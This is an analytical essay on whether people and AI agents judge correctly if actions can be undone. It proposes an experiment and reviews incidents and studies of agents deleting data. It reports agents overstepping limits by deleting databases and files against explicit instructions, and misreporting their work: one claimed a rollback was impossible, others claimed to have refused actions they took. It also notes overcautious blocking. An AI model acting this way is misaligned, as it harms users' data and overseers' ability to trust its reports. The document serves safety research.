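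To test this, an experiment should use a factorial design, with every combination of three factors: whether the action is actually reversible, what the prompt says about its reversibility, and whether another person sees the result.

Deleting a file would work better as the test action than sending an email, because a file can be in a private or shared folder, while an email almost always reaches someone else. Participants could first write a short text and earn a bonus if it still exists at the end. An agent would then tidy the folder and ask permission for each deletion. Most requests would be to delete useless duplicates, but one would be to delete the participant's text.

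| | Private folder | Shared folder |
|---|---|---|
| Participants can restore the file | The file goes to a trash that only the participant can see | The file goes to a trash, and a partner gets a notice |
| Participants can't restore the file | The system erases the file | The system erases the file, and a partner gets a notice |

The partner shouldn't need the file, because otherwise sharing the folder would raise the stakes as well as the visibility. A reversible deletion is bound to be less risky than a permanent one, so holding the stakes constant means fixing *L*, the loss if the deletion is a mistake and nobody reverses it. Here *L* is the bonus.

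In each of these four situations, a third of the participants would read in the prompt that they can restore the file, a third would read that they can't, and a third would read nothing about whether they can.

| What the prompt states | The file is restorable | The file isn't restorable |
|---|---|---|
| You can restore it | True | False, and encourages overestimating |
| You can't restore it | False, and encourages underestimating | True |
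| Nothing | Shows what people assume | Shows what people assume |

The false statements change what people believe without changing the system. If every statement were true, people might be cautious because a trash icon was missing rather than because of the statement. The prompts without a statement are closest to everyday life, where people rely on their own mental models.

The experiment could also include a version in which recovery takes more effort, such as having to ask an administrator to restore the file. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), which sorts the effects of actions in mobile apps, began with separate categories for actions that users can reverse instantly and actions that take several steps to reverse. The researchers should try the recovery themselves from a participant's account, much as Waghmare and Sufi did with their text files and browser drafts, instead of relying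 on the system's documentation.

The hardest part is asking participants what they believe. A question about recovery just before the decision could make them more cautious, as in Peer and Acquisti's study. If the question comes afterwards, people who approved a deletion may persuade themselves that it was safe. The researchers could ask half the participants before the decision and half after it, and compare the two groups. The question should be specific, such as "If you allow this and change your mind in an hour, how likely is it that you could get the file back yourself?"

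The answers would show who was wrong and in which direction. But comparing people who were right with people who were wrong could mislead, because those who assume that every file is recoverable may also be careless in other ways. Each person sees a randomly assigned statement, so if "you can restore it" raises both the average belief in recovery and the approval rate, carelessness can't explain the difference.

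The researchers should count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful approvals. Otherwise, a warning that frightened people into denying every request, including requests to delete duplicates, would look like a complete success.

The experiment would have to be much larger than those described above. Suppose the true approval rates are 35% for one statement and 45% for another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 370 people for each statement, or about 1,100 for three statements, if each person made one decision that counted. Finding out whether a statement has a bigger effect in a shared folder than in a private one would take more people. Afterward, the researchers would have to pay everyone the bonus and explain why some of the prompts were false.

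If people's approval depends on whether they believe an action can be undone, correcting their beliefs should improve their decisions. But people who correctly think a deletion is final might approve it just as often as people who expect to find the file in the trash. In that case, better information about recovery wouldn't prevent the loss.

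## When agents have destroyed data, who was wrong about recovery?

AI agents have destroyed data that people cared about, and some of those people have described what happened. They may have misjudged what they could recover, but it's also possible that the agent misinformed them or that a backup failed. Sometimes the user may have been wrong only about what the agent would do.

Five widely reported incidents took place between July 2025 and November 2026.

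| What the agent deleted | Its task | Protection in place | What it said afterwards | What people got back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A live database on Replit, July 2025 | Build an app | An order to make no changes | Rollback was impossible | The database, by rollback |
| PocketOS's database, April 2026 | A routine task | A rule against irreversible actions without permission | Deleting a database volume is "irreversible" | The data, two days later |
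| 48,218 project files, September 2026 | Rebuild a test copy | An order to leave the originals alone, and a local Git history | "I broke something" | No known recovery |
| The edit of a television season, October 2026 | Unclear | A backup system | Unclear | None of the edit, though the raw footage survived |
| A law professor's notes and syllabus, November 2026 | Renumber pages | Copies in Dropbox | It had been careless | The files |

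The third column lists what people had in place, which isn't the same as what they believed about recovery. Someone who orders an agent not to touch a file wants to keep it, but may have no view on whether they could get it back.

### When the agent was wrong about recovery

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a service for writing and running software in a browser. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

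This is the clearest case of an agent misreporting whether data could be recovered. Lemkin may have doubted the agent, or he may have thought it was probably right and tried the rollback anyway because he had little to lose.

Trying was sensible either way. Let *s* be the chance that a recovery attempt works, *L* the time needed to recreate the data by hand, and *t* the time the attempt takes. The attempt saves time on average if

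*sL* > *t*.

If a rollback takes ten minutes and recreating the data would take 40 hours, the rollback is worth trying whenever *s* is above about 0.4%. Even a user who is 99% sure that the agent is right should try it. They should first save a copy of the current state, because a rollback can erase more recent work.

If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have recreated the data by hand, and everyone would have counted the incident as a permanent loss. People discover that an agent was wrong to say their data was gone only if someone tries to recover it anyway, so published incidents probably understate how often agents make this mistake.

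The agent in the PocketOS case also called a deletion irreversible, but it is harder to judge what it meant. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, gave a routine task to Cursor, a programming agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked it to explain, it wrote that deleting a database volume (the storage that holds the data) was "the most destructive, irreversible action possible" and "far worse than a force push".

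PocketOS recovered its data two days later, so the deletion was not final. But the agent was describing this kind of deletion in general, and it may have been right about what it could undo itself. If only the company hosting the database could restore the volume, for example, neither the agent nor Crane could undo the deletion without its help. The comparison with a force-push was reasonable, since a force-push usually leaves the dropped commits on somebody's computer.

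*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) adds that the PocketOS agent reportedly deleted backups too. If so, the recovered data must have come from another copy or from deleted backups that someone was able to restore.

Crane told reporters that "reservations made in the last three months are gone". Taken literally, this was also wrong. But he may only have meant that the company couldn't access them at the time, so the quotation doesn't show that he thought the loss was permanent.

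The agent's explanation also doesn't show that it had classed the deletion as irreversible before carrying it out, because it wrote the explanation afterwards, in reply to a question. The company's rule barred the agent from taking "destructive" or "irreversible" actions without explicit permission. The agent could have broken this rule by ignoring it or by failing to recognise that it applied. An agent that can't tell which actions are irreversible won't reliably ask before taking one, even if it tries to follow the rule.

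Recovering the data did not reverse all the effects of losing it. PocketOS was down for 30 hours over a weekend, and its customers lost access to their records and bookings. If a rental business turned someone away during that time, restoring its bookings later couldn't undo that.

### When the backup failed or disappeared too

The television case is the clearest example of a backup that existed but didn't work. An agent deleted the finished Swedish season of the athletic competition show *The Challenge* a few weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The account comes from the newspaper Aftonbladet's unnamed sources, who said the agent had access to the production server. The programme director blamed the loss of the edit on a failed backup system. The raw footage survived, so the makers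 can edit the whole season again, but they would have to repeat months of work, and the result won't be exactly the same.

TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI. Both accounts could be true, since a person may, for example, have given the agent more access than it needed or failed to check the backups.

Somebody at the production may have believed that the backups were working, but there is no direct evidence. They may instead have known about a fault and not yet fixed it. A person who trusts a backup can understand how the system is meant to work and still be wrong about whether it is working that day. The best way to check is to restore something from it before anything goes wrong.

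In the September case, a single deletion destroyed the files and the history that could have restored them. The developer, whom the agent addressed as Craig, was using Claude Code to repair software that analysed historical stock-options data. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the first 10 of 11 repair jobs went smoothly. The last was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project in which the agent could test its repairs without touching the working files.

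The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders. If *mirror\prices* is a junction to *project\prices*, anyone who opens it sees the files in the real project. Deleting the junction itself removes only the pointer, but deleting everything inside it removes the real files.

Claude Code made the second kind of deletion. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the agent found the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote another to delete the old copy first. This script followed the junctions into the live project and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believes the other 48,218 were working files.

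The script also reached the hidden folder where Git keeps a project's history. Git's list of file names survived but the stored contents did not, so Git could still list thousands of files that it could not restore. Anyone who saw the list could easily have thought the files were recoverable. Methods for rescuing lost commits, such as the reflog, did not help because they depend on what is in that folder. Gray's story of Hansel and Gretel fits this case, because the data needed for recovery was stored where the same accident could destroy it.

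SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable. People on Reddit, where the developer told the story, suggested recovery software and the snapshots that Windows sometimes keeps of a disk. Either might have saved some files even with the Git history gone.

An attempt to undo a mistake can also destroy data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home directory, which holds a user's own files, for a temporary backup, then deleted the contents to correct its error. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, also from Tom's Hardware, reports that another developer lost a 700 GB home directory while testing safeguards against deletion. That developer clearly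 knew that agents can delete things they shouldn't, so ignorance of the risk is unlikely to explain the loss.

### What were the users relying on?

Craig's instructions are the best evidence of what any of these users expected. Cross reports that they included "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". Craig presumably expected the agent to obey. If so, he was wrong about what the agent would do, but not necessarily about what he could recover if it disobeyed.

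He later admitted that he had no up-to-date copy of the project in a remote repository, and many Reddit commenters criticised him for this. He may have overestimated reversibility by thinking the local Git history was enough protection, or he may equally have known that he needed a remote copy and put off making one.

It's unclear from the accounts whether Craig approved the script that deleted the old mirror. If he had been prompted to approve deleting the mirror, it would have been reasonable to agree, because it was a disposable copy that the agent was about to rebuild. He could have been right that deleting the mirror was harmless and still have lost the project, which the script also deleted. Knowing more about what can be recovered wouldn't have helped him unless he also knew where the junctions led.

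The law professor's case has even less evidence of a mistaken belief. William Baude, of the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. He returned from lunch to find that it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. The agent admitted, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*.

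Tom's Hardware and Cross both report that Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, though only Cross specifies that he used its version history. Baude may have known all along that Dropbox would have the files, or he may have found out that afternoon. He published the story as a warning, but he could have been alarmed that an agent had deleted the files even if he fully expected to recover them.

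Cross sensibly concludes from this case that people should keep their safety net outside the agent's reach. A synced folder meets this standard only partly, because deletions sync too. Dropbox keeps deleted files and old versions for a while. An agent that can only work on a laptop's files can't clear them, but one with access to the person's Dropbox account might be able to. Baude also noticed the loss quickly, before Dropbox could purge anything.

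### How common are these errors?

These incidents show that agents delete data nobody asked them to delete, that they can be wrong about whether it is recoverable, and that even a successful recovery can be burdensome. The incidents can't show how often any of this happens. A user who restores a deleted file from the trash in ten seconds has no reason to report it, and a company that loses data may prefer not to disclose it. The same five incidents could have come from a few thousand risky deletions or from many millions.

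Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed how many files Craig lost, and his Reddit post is no longer up.

A much larger collection of complaints doesn't solve the problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examined 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI, looking for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way the user hadn't expected or wanted. A language model sorted the complaints into 23 categories and found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts.

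| Type of failure | Number | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Acting outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Misstating what exists or what state it is in | 213 | 3.2% |
| Misstating what tools the agent has | 204 | 3.1% |

The 4.2% is a share of the failures people complained about, not of all tasks. The category also covers consequential actions that were easy to reverse. In a check against human judgements, the model found only about two-thirds of the failures that people identified, though it was usually right when it reported one.

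None of the 23 categories specifically covers false statements about recovery. The Replit agent's claim would probably count as misstating what exists, because the agent said that the old versions of the database were gone. The claim also resembles a complaint in the last category, about an agent that said it couldn't send email even though it had access to the user's Gmail account. Both agents wrongly denied that something was possible, and a user who believed them would have had no reason to try it.

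Mittal and colleagues also tested whether the number of complaints about a failure reflected how many people had experienced it. They showed 73 frequent users of AI agents descriptions of the failures and asked which ones they had encountered. The ranking by Reddit complaints was almost unrelated to the ranking by how many participants had encountered each failure (a correlation of 0.031, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Some failures evidently prompt people to post much more than others do.

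### Do people delegate again after a failure?

Each of the 73 participants considered five types of failure, which produced 365 sets of ratings. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who hadn't experienced it but thought it plausible. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate to an agent in future.

Mittal and colleagues compare this with research on risky choices, in which people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience. The failures participants had experienced may also have been milder than the ones described to them. The study recruited people who used agents often, so it would have missed anyone who gave up on agents after losing something important.

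Easy recovery could be another reason. When an agent exceeded its task, participant P034 used Git to list and discard all its changes, then redid the work by hand. P034 called the failure "slightly serious" and was somewhat likely to delegate again. P053, who never merged an agent's overcomplicated work into the project, rated the failure "not at all serious" and was extremely likely to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues find these ratings surprisingly low given how much work the two had thrown away. The ratings make more sense if the participants based them on lasting damage, because there was none.

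This is speculation, because the study didn't record whether each failure was reversible. To test it, the researchers could ask participants how much they had lost for good and compare people who recovered everything with people who didn't.

P034's method is safe only if the user committed everything before the agent started, because *git checkout* discards the user's own uncommitted edits along with the agent's.

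Among people who had experienced a failure, the most common long-term response was to change the agent's instructions (36% of the measures they described). People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. The incidents give some reason to prefer permissions, because Lemkin, Craig and PocketOS had all given their agents instructions that should have prevented the deletions. These incidents are a biased test of instructions, since nobody reports the disasters that an instruction prevented. Still, if Craig had denied the agent permission to change the live project, the script could have followed all 614 junctions without deleting any working files.

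Participants also described checking the agent's work more closely. P034 now reviews every change before committing it instead of trusting the agent's summary. This can reveal a deletion while recovery is still possible, though it can't prevent one. Participants considered an agent acting without permission to be one of the more serious failures and one of the harder ones to notice.

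## Can an approval prompt say correctly whether an action can be undone?

After interviewing practitioners, Salerno and colleagues suggest that an approval prompt could tell users whether they will be able to undo an action. The prompt can correct a user's mistaken belief only if it is accurate, so somebody has to work out, before the agent acts, whether the action can be undone.

Waghmare and Sufi have tried to do this systematically. Their Reversibility Classes, published in November 2026, sort agents' actions into five levels.

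| Class | When an action belongs to it | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | It changes nothing | Let the agent act |
| R1, restorable | Whoever acts has a full record of the earlier state and can restore it alone, and no outsider has seen the change | Let the agent act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action makes up for it at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or set a budget in advance |
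| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Never let the agent act on its own |

Suppose an agent edits a private report. The edit is R1 if the system has saved a copy of the old text and the agent has permission to restore it. If the system has not saved a copy, the same edit is R4.

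Buying a train ticket is R2 if the company will refund it for a fixed $20 fee. If an employee decides whether to grant each refund, the purchase is closer to R3. Publishing a post is R4 even if the author can delete it a minute later, because someone may have read it by then.

The class therefore depends on the details of each request, and Waghmare and Sufi's program checks those details against a list of rules. Safe rules are hard to write. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can also call a function that changes something.

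### Do tools already describe their own effects?

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other software. A tool's developer can attach four hints to it: whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a request is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world.

None of these hints shows whether an action can be undone. In the Model Context Protocol's developer documentation, the opposite of "destructive" is "additive". Publishing a post only adds something, so by this definition it isn't destructive. Moving a file to the trash is arguably destructive, although the user can restore it. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a proposal for a separate hint about reversibility.

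Waghmare and Sufi tested how much the existing hints reveal by comparing them with a registry they had drafted with AI assistance. The registry classifies 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. They converted the hints into classes with a simple rule. Read-only tools became R0, and other tools that deal with the outside world became R4. Of the remaining tools, destructive ones became R3 and the rest became R1.

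Of the 481 tools with usable hints, 118 (24.5%) had hints that differed from the registry. Most of the hints that matched were for tools that change nothing.

| Class in the registry | Tools compared | Hints gave the same class |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 303 | 280 (92%) |
| R1 | 28 | 7 (25%) |
| R2 | 13 | 0 |
| R3 | 39 | 3 (8%) |
| R4 | 98 | 73 (74%) |

The hints matched the registry for only 83 of the 178 tools that change something (47%). They could never match for R2, because no combination of hints means that an action can be compensated.

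Suppose a system asked for approval before using any tool rated R2 or higher. If it relied on the hints instead of the registry, it would skip the prompt for 20 tools that need one by the registry's ratings, and show a prompt for 41 that don't. The registry is a draft, so some of these mismatches may be errors in the registry.

Many tools have no hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 MCP servers at random and managed to start 195. Of the 2,766 tools on those 195 servers, 58.8% had no hints. Under the standard, such tools are treated as the worst case by default, so Waghmare and Sufi's conversion would class them as R4, even if they only look up the weather.

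Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools on servers they could reach over the internet. Only 12.9% had a meaningful hint about whether they were destructive (the hint is irrelevant for read-only tools). No hint covers how to compensate for an action or hold it back.

Hints can also be false. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) warn that a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files. They also reported in March 2026 that programs used the hints mainly to decide when to ask for confirmation, and that none showed them in the approval prompt.

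### Would someone else choose the same class?

Sufi reviewed 150 tools from the registry and rated how hard it would be to undo the actions of 148 of them. Only 75 of the ratings (51%) matched the registry's. Sufi rated the action as harder to undo than the registry did in 67 cases, and as easier in six.

This doesn't mean that the registry is right half the time, because nobody established the true class of each tool. When the registry and the review differ, either could be wrong. In one case, an AI had suggested R0 for a browser search tool because it overlooked an option for saving the results to a file.

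The review doesn't show how often independent people would agree, either. Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools. Since AI had also helped draft the registry, some of the matches may reflect assumptions the AI systems shared.

The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, which were the hardest to agree on. If the match rate within each class held for the whole registry, the overall rate would be about 74%.

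The review matched the registry on 28 of 34 R0 tools and 30 of 34 R4 tools, but on only one of the 31 R1 tools. To users, R1 would mean that they can restore exactly what they had.

Some of these differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. For example, editing a shared calendar may automatically notify a colleague. Under the registry's rules, such incidental notifications don't count, and the rating depends only on whether the calendar entry can be restored. A reviewer who counts the notification as a disclosure would choose R4. Two reviewers could therefore agree on every fact and still give the user opposite answers, so a prompt should specify what undoing the action means.

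### Does the undo actually work?

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether certain recovery methods worked. Restoring an earlier state can erase a colleague's later work, as it did in their tests on text files described earlier. Suppose an agent mistakenly changes "$5,000" to "$50,000" in a budget at 10:00, and a colleague, Lena, adds a paragraph about travel at 11:00. If the user notices the mistake at noon and restores the version from before 10:00, Lena's paragraph will be erased too.

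| Recovery method | The wrong figure | Lena's paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the copy saved before the agent's edit | Gone | Gone |
| Restore that copy only if nobody has edited the file since | Still there | Still there |
| Remove only the agent's edit | Gone | Still there |

The prompt "you can restore the earlier version" would be true at both 10:00 and noon, but by noon, restoring it would destroy Lena's work.

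Undoing a Git commit can remove the wrong commit. The registry lists going back one commit as the way to undo one. If Lena commits her own work after the agent does, this removes her commit from the branch and keeps the agent's. In the test, her files stayed on the disk. Another version of the undo first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest. It wasn't, so the undo stopped and Lena's commit stayed on the branch.

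The same undo worked for an ordinary commit, but not for one that completed a merge. In the merge case, the undo restored the files and the branch but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress, so committing again would create an ordinary commit instead of a merge.

The tests on SQLite, a small database system, also had mixed results. The tool for changing data made each change permanent before it reported back, so a later rollback command could not undo it. A second update could restore the old value if it had been saved, even after someone had edited a different row. If someone had since changed the same row, this update left the newer value in place.

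In the browser tests described earlier, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved drafts in plain text boxes when a closed tab was reopened, but not after the browser restarted. A user who had seen drafts return in reopened tabs could easily expect them to survive a restart too.

These experiments can show that a particular claim about recovery is false, but not how many of the registry's 536 entries are correct. The program's rules passed all 738 automated checks, but those checks would not catch a wrong rule, because their expected answers came from the same rules.

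### Can language models judge reversibility?

Nobody could write a registry entry for every action an agent might take, so it would help if a language model could judge reversibility on the spot. *From Interaction to Impact* tested this in 2024 for actions in mobile apps. Its researchers held workshops with 12 experts, who found that reversibility was more complicated than the researchers had assumed. The final scheme has five categories:

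- The user can reverse the action instantly.
- Reversing it takes several steps.
- Reversing it takes several steps within a time limit.
- How to reverse it depends on the stage, as when an order has already shipped.
- Reversing it needs outside help.

A separate category covers what remains afterwards, such as a confirmation email for a cancelled order.

Trained annotators then used screenshots and descriptions to label the reversibility of recorded actions. The first two annotators chose the same category only 55.5% of the time, and a third settled their disagreements. The five models tested, including GPT-4, matched the final label 47% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt.

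The models were also sometimes too cautious. GPT-4 judged that clearing a calculator's history would have a significant impact, although the history was empty.

These scores are from models that are now old. They also measure agreement with people's judgements of screenshots. Those judgements may be wrong, because the annotators did not try to reverse the actions. Because people so rarely agreed with each other, even a model that was always right about what the apps could undo might have scored poorly.

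More recent studies have mostly tested what agents do, which depends on more than their judgement of reversibility. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave 17 models two versions of each task, one in which the agent should act and one in which it should hold back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused, so users can't rely on an agent's account to know whether they need to recover something.

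Telling a model what a tool does may not be enough to make it ask before acting. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examines small models that people can run themselves. In one test, a model with four billion parameters deleted things or sent messages 94 times without confirmation. Training taught such models to ask first when using familiar tools, but they did so much less often with new ones. Labeling each tool's effects in its description helped only a little.

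Their labels use "destructive" for any action that can't be taken back, including sending an email. An MCP developer could correctly mark a tool that sends email as non-destructive, because sending only adds a message. A user who saw only the word "destructive" in a prompt could not tell which meaning applied.

### What if the agent knows it can undo the action?

A label can also change the agent's behaviour. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ambiguous requests, such as to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation when there were two under that name. In one condition, the search displayed one reservation and a note that there were two. A careful agent would open the other one or ask which one the user meant.

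Most of the tests used actions that could not be undone. The researchers also tested 13 agents on a version in which the tool's description said the action was reversible and a restore tool was available. Some agents that had held back acted more often in this version. For instance, four agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when a request named one clear record and then an ambiguous one.

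Acting first could be reasonable if the agent then told the user about the second reservation while there was still time to reverse the cancellation. Otherwise, the other Sophia Silva might not learn of the cancellation until she is at the airport. Of the 12 agents that acted after a search that mentioned a second match, 11 told the user about it in at most half of the cases.

Zhao and colleagues did not give this test to the newest Claude and GPT models. When the action was irreversible and the search mentioned a second match, those models always looked at the second match and never took the action, so they may also be more careful with reversible actions.

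### Which remedies depend on what the user believes?

Besides labelling, designers can prevent losses by showing a preview, delaying the action, using soft deletion or saving a snapshot automatically. Only some of these methods require the user to understand reversibility when approving the action.

| Remedy | Example | Must the user be right about reversibility when approving? | What can still go wrong |
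|---|---|---|---|
| Label with the recovery window | "You can restore this file until 4 January" | Yes, and the label is meant to help | The label is wrong, or the user doesn't read it |
| Preview | The agent shows an email before sending it | No, but they must spot the mistake | The preview leaves something out |
| Delayed commit | The system holds an email for 30 seconds | No | The user notices too late |
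| Soft deletion | The file goes to the trash | No | The trash is emptied before anyone looks |
| Automatic snapshot | The system copies a file before each edit | No | The copy is incomplete, or restoring it erases later work |

Soft deletion and snapshots make more actions reversible, which protects people who overestimate reversibility. Someone who carelessly approves a deletion because "it'll be in the trash" can recover the file if it does go there. But people who underestimate reversibility may never look for the file. The system could help them by showing a notice after the deletion, with a restore button and the deadline for using it.

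Neither remedy can take back a message. Trofimov and Novikov point out that a supplier may already have acted on an offer by the time a company withdraws it. A preview or a delay is more useful for actions like sending an offer, because the user can stop the offer before anyone sees it.

A booking system can delay an action, for example by holding a hotel room for an hour and releasing it unless the user confirms. Some actions can't be delayed this way. An agent negotiating a price has to send an offer to find out how the other side will respond.

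Snapshots can also be misleading if users don't know what they cover. Zhai and colleagues distinguish what an agent has in its context from what it has changed in the world. A program can always return the conversation to an earlier point, but that doesn't restore a file or an email. Users could easily think that a button labelled "rewind" does both.

Holding an action back spares the user from judging whether it's reversible, but the system then has to determine this. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents that users had falsely accused of making mistakes. The agents sometimes damaged correct work in response. One safeguard blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence of a mistake or the user confirmed a second time. It cut this over-correction by about 72%. A developer using such a safeguard still needs a list of destructive actions, and the safeguard wouldn't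 block any that were missing from the list.

### Could a label create false confidence?

Some evidence suggests that clear labels help. Hossain and colleagues found that people understood prompts better, and approved fewer unsafe actions, when the prompts explained the consequences. People also predicted the effect of deleting a message more accurately in WhatsApp, which had clearer wording, than in Skype. But neither study tested a label showing how long the user had to recover something. Waghmare and Sufi also caution that their results don't show that users would approve actions appropriately.

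A wrong label could be worse than no label if users trust it. Someone who is unsure whether they can restore a file might copy it before letting an agent delete it. If the prompt labels the deletion "can be undone", they may skip the copy and then lose the file if the label is wrong.

How accurate a label needs to be depends on what is at stake. Let *a* be the chance that "can be undone" is correct. As in the earlier model, *B* is the benefit of the action, *p* is the chance that it is a mistake, *R* is the cost of recovery, and *L* is the loss if recovery fails. When *L* is greater than *R*, approving is worthwhile on average if

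*a* > (*L* − *B*/*p*) / (*L* − *R*).

The earlier deletion saves $2 worth of time, has a 10% chance of being a mistake and costs $1 to reverse. If losing the file would cost $50, the label has to be right at least 61% of the time; if losing it would cost $5,000, that rises to 99.6%. A label that is right 95% of the time is accurate enough for the $50 file but not for the $5,000 one, and a user who believes it would approve both deletions.

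If designers labelled every uncertain action irreversible as a precaution, users would see warnings about many harmless actions, because so many MCP tools lack hints. Users might then stop reading the warnings.

Refusing such actions automatically can also stop an agent from doing its job. Kang and colleagues tested their recovery scores in simulated customer service, blocking any change that scored below 0.8. Average performance improved in only eight of 18 combinations of model and type of business. In retail, it fell for five of the six models. Customers often want things that are hard to reverse, so correctly labeling an action that way is a reason to check with them but not necessarily to refuse.

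A prompt is less likely to mislead if it replaces "can be undone" with a narrower label, such as "You can restore this file from your trash until 4 January. Your colleagues will lose access until you do." This tells the user who can restore the file, how and for how long. It also mentions the colleagues' loss of access in the meantime, which restoring the file later won't undo. If the system can't determine whether a backup exists, the prompt should state that.

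A label that is correct at first can go out of date. An agent may ask to place an order that the shop will cancel for free until it ships. If the parcel has left by the time the user changes their mind, they will have to return it. MCP's maintainers are discussing whether some hints should be set when the agent uses a tool rather than in advance. That would keep the prompt accurate when it appears, but the user would still need to know when free cancellation ends.
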